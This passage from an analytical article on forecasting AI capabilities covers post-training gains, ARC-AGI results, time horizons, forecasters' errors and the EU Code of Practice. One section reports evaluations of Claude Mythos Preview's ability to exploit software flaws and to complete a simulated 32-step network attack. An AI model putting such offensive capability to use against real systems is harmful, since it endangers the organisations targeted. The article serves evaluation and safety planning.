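Suppose that a model trained with compute C scores p, and that with the enhancement it scores p*. The next step is to estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, researchers trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The table gives some of the other estimates, along with the compute needed to run a model with each technique, as a multiple of the compute needed without it.

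| Technique | Benchmark | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language) | more than 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | many | more than 9 | none | 10 times |
| Tools (Toolformer) | facts, mathematics, dates | more than 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Scaffolding for an agent | HumanEval (programming) | more than 10 | none | about 80 times |
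| A second model picks from 100 solutions | mathematics | more than 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text | mathematics | more than 67 | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% of pretraining. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they don't have much confidence in any single estimate. Most of the figures are minimums, because they could establish only that the improved model had beaten some larger one.

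A high figure can also mean that pretraining compute barely helps on the benchmark. If each tenfold increase in compute adds s points to the score, and a technique adds Δ points, the compute-equivalent gain is

10^(Δ/s)

A technique that adds 10 points is then worth a factor of 10 if s is 10, but a factor of 100 if s is 5. The gains were also often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions was worth a factor of more than 3,900 on tests of that skill, but nothing on many other language tests.

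A forecaster could use these figures by reading the pretraining curve at a higher level of compute. If the planned run uses 10²⁵ operations and the expected techniques are worth a factor of 5 in compute, the forecast is the score at 5 × 10²⁵. It is hard to know what several techniques are worth together. Two that are each worth a factor of 5 would be worth a factor of 25 if they were independent, and much less if they fixed the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues left this open, along with whether the gains grow or shrink as models get bigger.

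They suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by applying protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, because later techniques could close the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that danger begins at a score of 60%, that each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, and that techniques equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute are likely to appear after release. The buffer should then be 15 × log₁₀ 5, or about 10 points, so the measures should start at about 50%.

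### From 5% to 76% in 2024

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, are the best-known example of a capability gain added after pretraining. Their most striking results came on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The test taker has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, which takes a person about 30 seconds. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles doesn't help much.

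*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives scores for a preview version of o3 and for OpenAI's earlier models. The o1 score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

| Model | Year of result | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% |
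| o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | December 2024 | 87.5% |

The first reasoning model, o1-preview, was not a great surprise on this test. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% in about a tenth of the time. The big gain came between o1-preview and o3, and most of it did not depend on making an enormous number of attempts. With six attempts, o3 scored 58 points higher than o1-preview. Using 172 times as much compute added another 12 points, or about 5 for each tenfold increase, and raised the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560. A person would do one for about $5.

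ARC Prize called the result "surprising" and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. The GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%, and at that pace they would have needed more than fifty years to reach o3's lower score. But specialised programs had been doing much better for years, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and an entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by training a model during the test itself. By December 2024, a large combination of cheap competition entries could score 81%. These scores are for a different set of hidden puzzles, but they make o3's result look much less like a break with the past.

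ARC Prize explained the jump by suggesting that a language model stores a huge number of small reusable procedures, and that o3 could combine them into a new one by searching through possible chains of reasoning. It admitted it was speculating about how o3 worked. It was more confident that putting more compute into GPT-4 could not have produced these scores. Later evidence supports this, as the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

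Davidson and colleagues' measure breaks down in a case like this. Even if each tenfold increase in pretraining compute had added five points, o3's lead over GPT-4o would equal a roughly 10¹⁴-fold increase in compute. No affordable pretraining run would have closed the gap.

Practice on the benchmark's puzzles may account for part of the o3 preview's gain. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that practice material accounted for nearly all of newer models' advantage on two other benchmarks. Testing the public version of o3 would not show how much the practice helped the preview, because OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the model it released in April 2025 was different.

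### Known beforehand, and underrated

Most of this was already known. Step-by-step prompting dates from 2022. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues cited work by Villalobos and Atkinson on improving performance by using more compute at run time, and by Anderljung and colleagues on improving models after release. According to ARC Prize, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind hinted in June 2023 that his company was working on the same kind of search that o3 seemed to use. But Davidson and colleagues wrote that there had been "little focus" on such gains in the forecasting literature, which had concentrated on the compute, data and algorithms that go into pretraining.

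People could also have tested for the effect with models they already had. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each ARC puzzle, then ran them on the puzzle's examples to see which ones worked. This method scored 43%, whereas GPT-4o on its own scored 5% or 9%, depending on the set of puzzles. The score rose by about the same amount each time the number of programs doubled. OpenAI published a chart showing the same pattern for o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition.

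ARC Prize described both results in September 2024, three months before o3, but doubted how far the pattern would continue. It estimated that beating the benchmark by brute force would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, and it expected systems like o1 to keep struggling with problems that need a new line of reasoning. ARC Prize had identified the right cause but underestimated its effect, which is a parameter error. A forecaster who simply extended the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4o would have left that cause out, making it a neglected mechanism.

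The o3 result is weaker evidence of a surprise than its reputation suggests. ARC Prize compared o3 with the scores of earlier models but cited no forecast with a number and a range against which to check the result. The article's author also had a reason to favor the explanation it gave, having previously described search guided by a neural network as the best route to human-level AI. The explanation may well be right, but longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and practice on the puzzles all arrived in the same model, which makes their effects hard to separate. Khatri and colleagues put the increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold. Greenblatt's experiment shows that a test needing few resources could have revealed the effect of many attempts, but such a test could not have revealed what the extra training would do.

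### How far the gains can be extrapolated

Forecasters who include these gains need to know how regular the gains are. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking how good a model can become after post-training if its pretraining compute is fixed. They collected about 5,000 existing results for openly available models and tested more than 2,000 further models, on six benchmarks.

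Models with similar pretraining compute can get very different scores because developers post-train them differently. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve near the top of the data, placed so that 98% of the models at each level of compute fall below it. The curve estimates the score a developer with good post-training can expect to reach. For a model pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, it gives 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU) and 54% on the hardest problems of a mathematics test called MATH.

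To test whether the curve holds over time, researchers fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, between 96% and 100% of the newer models fell below the old curve, close to the intended 98%. In mathematics, more of the newer models scored above it than intended. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

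The comparison with base models helps explain the difference. On MMLU-Pro, base models were already close to the curve, so post-training had little to add, but they were far below it in mathematics and instruction following. A forecast that ignores post-training would therefore be roughly right about a knowledge test and badly wrong about a mathematics test.

These checks are limited evidence that the curve is stable, because most of the periods were only three months long and the checks covered only levels of compute that earlier models had already reached. The curve missed the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed it by 3.6. A longer check, using models released up to March 2026, a year after the original data ended, is more convincing. The old curve still lay above nearly all the best results outside mathematics. But Zhang and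 colleagues point out that a new kind of training recipe could raise the whole curve, and that forecasters would notice when newer models began to exceed it. The method can therefore detect a neglected mechanism only after it arrives, though soon after.

Khatri and colleagues studied reinforcement learning directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows

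R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. If R₀ is 0.20, A is 0.60, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours (all invented), the score is 0.40 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.53 after 50,000 and 0.56 after 100,000.

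The researchers fitted the formula to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. It also worked for a larger model, whose run they extended from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. These are good forecasts, but they reach only two to three times beyond the data, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score reached a thousand times beyond. They also rely on data from partway through reinforcement learning, so they can't be made before training starts. The researchers tested the fit on mathematics problems held back from the collection used for training. The larger model's AIME scores also improved with training, but the formula doesn't predict performance in law or biology.

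The ceiling, A, depended on the method. Some methods that looked better early in a run had lower ceilings and would have ended up worse. One small technical correction raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecaster using last year's method could get the shape of the curve right and still miss the ceiling by 0.09.

It is also hard to estimate a ceiling before a run gets near it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most runs stop long before they level off, and compares the formula above with a simpler one that has no ceiling at all:

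R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref)

Both fitted the data almost perfectly (average R² above 0.99), although one implies that progress will stop and the other that it won't. Extrapolations up to about twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but varied more for coding and planning.

### Scores that depend on the test setup

A model no longer has one score on a benchmark, because the result also depends on run-time compute and scaffolding. Elicitation is the effort to make a model show what it can do, and evaluators who do too little of it will underestimate the model. The later versions of Chollet's benchmark give some well-documented examples.

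ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of puzzle but takes people about ten times as long. According to ARC Prize, the best commercial model in late 2025 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system that ran Gemini 3 Pro through rounds of refinement scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24% the year before, and that four teams passed 85%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard using an open model, four modest chips and twelve hours. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any one component, so a forecaster looking for a single omitted cause would not have found one.

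Some of the progress on both older versions may come from practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers have trained models on very large numbers of them, deliberately or not. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's code for colours, in which 3 means green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. That July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics.

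OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the model's low score to the test software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. These changes involved no training, and they raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while cutting the model's output to a sixth of what it had been.

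OpenAI wanted a higher score, so its choice of settings needs some scrutiny. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that software built for the benchmark is unfair, but general settings available to every customer are acceptable if the tester reports them along with the cost. That seems right, and it means the original score of 7.8% understated what ordinary customers could get from the model.

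By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the reasoning |
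|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the standard setup, more effort raised the score by 24 points and lowered the total cost, because the model needed fewer moves to finish each game. In the other setup, more effort made no clear difference, because the model already scored near the maximum. Switching from the standard setup to the other one at medium effort added 60 points, more than raising the effort did in either setup.

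These results don't fit the rule, suggested by o1 and o3, that each tenfold increase in run-time compute adds a few points. How much extra reasoning helps depends on whether the model retains its earlier reasoning. A forecaster who knew everything about GPT-6 Astra's training but nothing about the test software could have mispredicted its score by more than half the scale.

Scaffolding can make an even larger difference. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30% to 100% when the model ran inside NVIDIA's agent system. The two scores come from different test conditions, and NVIDIA was promoting its own system, so the 70-point difference is not a clean measure of the scaffolding's effect.

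## Benchmark jumps and the record of forecasters

When o3 did so well on ARC-AGI-1, there was no published forecast with a number and a range to compare the result with. Since early 2025, people have published such forecasts for several other measures of AI, and many of the target dates have passed or are close. Most of the forecasts were too low, though a few were too high.

### Forecasts and results

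Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who had read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well.

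Many of the numbers come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who forecast AI progress. Todd joined it in August 2025 and admits that he rushed his answers. One question was about FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and another was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Todd's forecasts for both were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than he did.

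| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| The same | Todd: 6 hours by the end of 2026 (range about 5 to 9) | On course in October 2026 |
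| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Some of these misses are much worse than others. Revenue reached the forecast level about five months early, while the LiveCodeBench Pro score was already more than double Todd's forecast a full year before the deadline. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

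Two of Todd's five formal forecasts were much too low, and the results fell outside his stated ranges. That alone is weak evidence that his ranges were too narrow. If each range had an 80% chance of containing the result, two or more misses in five would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, and more often if both misses had the same cause. The direction of the errors is more informative, because nearly all the forecasters on the panel erred on the low side on the technical questions, even though they had different backgrounds and answered separately.

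### Thirty years or 21 months

The largest miss was in research mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. It asked them when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, the median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

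Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted this, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

A median date doesn't show how much probability the researchers gave to an early solution. Todd did give a probability, 7% by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He hadn't expected models to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The second mistake concerns the last step of the forecasting chain, from test score to usefulness. Good scores often make a model look more useful than it is, but FrontierMath turned out to be a better guide to research ability than Todd had thought.

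### Mostly a wrong rate

AI progress sped up in 2024, partly because of reasoning models. Todd blames many of his errors on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one. The faster pace continued, and he had also given too little weight to the possibility of a further speed-up.

The choice of trend makes a big difference within a year, as time horizons show. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. If it starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

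H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The best time horizon at the end of 2025 was roughly 5 hours. If it doubles every 6.5 months, it will reach about 18 hours after a year (5 × 2^(12/6.5)). If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 50 hours (5 × 2^(12/3.6)). A forecaster who can't decide between the two trends might predict 30 hours, roughly the geometric mean. That would be 40% too low if the fast trend continued and two-thirds too high if the slow one returned.

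Hedging like this was reasonable in early 2025, because a year of fast progress was little evidence. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors, when a forecaster uses one year of data to predict two years ahead, two-thirds of the expected squared error comes from misjudging the average rate of progress.

Todd's other mistake was to misread progress on a logarithmic scale. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who adds two points every six months will expect 12% two years later, while one who doubles the score every six months will expect 64%.

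A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, so odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, are a better measure of progress near the top. FrontierMath went from 40% to 94% in about nine months, which took the odds from 0.67 to 15.7, or about four and a half doublings at one every two months. Todd's forecast of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 implies about six doublings in three to four years, or one every six to eight months. By this rough measure, the rate of improvement he forecast was three or four times too slow.

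These errors came more from wrong parameters than from neglected mechanisms. Todd's March 2025 article named four causes of progress (pretraining, reinforcement learning, run-time compute and scaffolding) and argued that all four would keep working through 2028. So far they have. His forecast included the right causes but underestimated how fast they would produce progress. As with o3, someone who had only extended the pre-2024 trend would have neglected a mechanism.

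The misses are also less independent than they look, because many of the worst were in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in these two subjects, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check, so the record doesn't show that forecasts of every ability should go up by the same amount.

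### A forecast withdrawn after seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made one of the few forecasts that came with a clear range. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon, at 50% success, that any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th percentile about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because progress might have sped up.

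In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She argued it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours.

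She did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. She relied more on which tasks AI had completed. The tests had 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from detailed specifications, which would take a person weeks or months.

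METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at about 27 hours. Taken at face value, 27 hours is close to the median Cotra had withdrawn and far below the guess she replaced it with. At the same pace, the longest horizon would reach about 35 hours in another six weeks, still within her January range.

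But METR had changed the tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended ones. Going from 5 hours to 27 in about a year would mean a doubling every five months, which doesn't fit METR's figure of 3.6 months. The new tasks may be harder for a model than old tasks of the same length, in which case 27 hours now represents more ability than it would have in January. Cotra had warned that her colleagues might struggle to build similar tasks long enough to measure the best models through the end of the year. Her January forecast can't be scored cleanly, because METR changed the measurement after she made it.

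### How much the tasks matter

METR had also revised its tasks in January, and this time it published both sets of results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 170 tasks to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks that take people eight hours or more. The horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. A trend becomes steeper when old models score lower and new ones score higher. The table gives METR's doubling times and what a 5-hour horizon would become after a year at each rate.

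| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | After a year | Doubling time, new tasks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 23 hours | 131 days | 35 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 51 hours | 89 days | 86 hours |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the new tasks could hardly affect the first row. In the other two rows, the period a forecaster chooses for the trend matters more than the tasks do. Even on the old tasks, continuing the trend since 2024 implied about 51 hours, which was above Cotra's 80th percentile.

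The time horizons are less certain than their trend. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Including the attempts at which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A forecast that the horizon will double three times is therefore more reliable than a forecast that it will reach 40 hours.

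The same multiple of task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

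This gives some support to the people who doubted the fast trend in early 2025. METR estimated a time horizon of about 6 minutes for GPT-4o and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than a year later, so models had just crossed most of the easy stretch. That was a reason to expect the horizon to grow more slowly afterward. Its growth didn't slow, which suggests that underlying progress after that point was faster than the graph alone would show.

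### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described "a leap" in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their systems. The model had also scored well above the trend on Anthropic's general capability index, but people were worried about its security skills.

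The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured some of these skills in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts at the attack.

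Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which looks like a sudden jump partly because finishing is scored as all or nothing. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI called the new model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. These scores depend a good deal on the setup, since the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit on run-time compute.

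Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, models would have reached this level around November 2026, but Mythos Preview reached it in April.

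Some people had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that people disagreed because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several benchmarks were so nearly saturated that they could hardly separate two strong models. On newer and harder benchmarks, the later version of Mythos Preview was clearly ahead.

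GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of trend too. Since models from two companies were above the trend line, the trend may have become steeper, which would make Mythos Preview less exceptional than its seven-month lead over the trend suggests. Epoch AI also built its index and drew the trend line after the model came out.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on the search. The startup AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used as examples. When the maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, tried Mythos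 Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which would still save people a lot of work.

The cause of the jump in exploitation is unclear. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Mythos as a general-purpose model with advanced security skills. That description is consistent with the skills having come from broader gains in coding and reasoning, but it doesn't rule out special training. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the trend once one accounts for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to make models larger is "effectively a trend break". On that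 view, a forecast based on dates alone left out model size, while one that included size could have been wrong only by expecting the increase in size to come later.

### One scenario, both ahead and behind

Most of the upward misses come from cautious forecasters. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, predicted too much progress in some cases and too little in others.

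At first the scenario looked too fast. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%. A commenter pointed out that the scenario's curve reached 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. Models didn't reach even 3 hours until April 2026. Another commenter noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, was 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of that month. The score had been about 64% when the scenario came out, so it had made roughly half the predicted gain. Both measures fell clearly short of the published forecasts, and these misses have had far less attention than FrontierMath.

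The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It projected $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures. Todd reports that events overall have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its creators presented it as the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later, so the scenario moved a little faster than they expected.

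In November 2026 the same group reported a surprise in the other direction. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and call it "very unexpected". They now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

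Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The range of 1.3 to 3 makes "five months ahead" a rough figure at best.

If the estimate is about right, it is another example of different forecasters making different types of error. *AI 2027* is largely about AI speeding up AI research, so it included this mechanism but misjudged the size of its effect. A forecaster who extends a benchmark curve without considering who is doing the research omits the mechanism.

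### Benchmarks and real work

Most of the forecasts so far concern benchmarks, and a forecaster can underestimate a model's score while overestimating how useful a model with that score will be in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this has happened on a very large scale. OpenAI and Google have released data on how well their models do at internal company tasks. Naam compared this data with the time horizons implied by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, converted to METR's scale. At 80% success, the implied horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

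Naam also gives larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, but these are less fair because they compare each company's internal results with the best model available anywhere. Dividing that model's expected horizon of 26.7 hours by these ratios gives horizons of about 12 minutes of real work for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

As Naam's critics have pointed out, a horizon at 80% success is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. Suppose 15% of the requests people make at work are impossible as stated, because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a model has to complete 94% of the possible ones (0.80 ÷ 0.85). If 20% are impossible, it has to complete all the others, and if 25% are, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, so some of the gap may reflect messy requests more than weak models. Critics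 have also suggested that the Epoch index is the wrong measure to convert, and that Anthropic, whose data Naam mostly lacked, may be far ahead of the other two.

These objections could shrink the ratio a great deal, but other evidence points the same way as Naam's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks at Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No one seems to have published a forecast for these tasks, so the results are not strictly downward surprises, but anyone who had used the models' benchmark scores to predict them would have been badly wrong.

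Forecasters most need to know whether the gap stays the same. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months, which a forecaster could add to the prediction. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied. Four months of data from one company is not much evidence, especially if employees give better models harder work. But if performance on real work keeps improving more slowly than performance on benchmarks, no fixed delay will correct the forecast.

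## What forecasts made before training are asked to include

Developers of the most advanced AI models now have some written duties to look ahead. The most detailed are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Union published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission says it gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

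A company that signs the Code has to define risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) has published a template for companies' safety frameworks that draws mainly on the Code and includes a section for these timelines.

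The Code also requires a company to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. The company must also run lighter tests during development at trigger points it chooses, which it can define by time, training compute, run-time compute or stage of development.

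This covers much of what went wrong in past forecasts. But the Code sets no size for the margin, makes the range optional, and doesn't explicitly require anyone to compare old estimates with what happened. A company could write "between 2027 and 2032" every year without anyone learning whether its ranges are any good. The estimate is also for a tier, not a particular training run, so a company can comply without forecasting what the model it is about to train will be able to do.

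### What the companies promise

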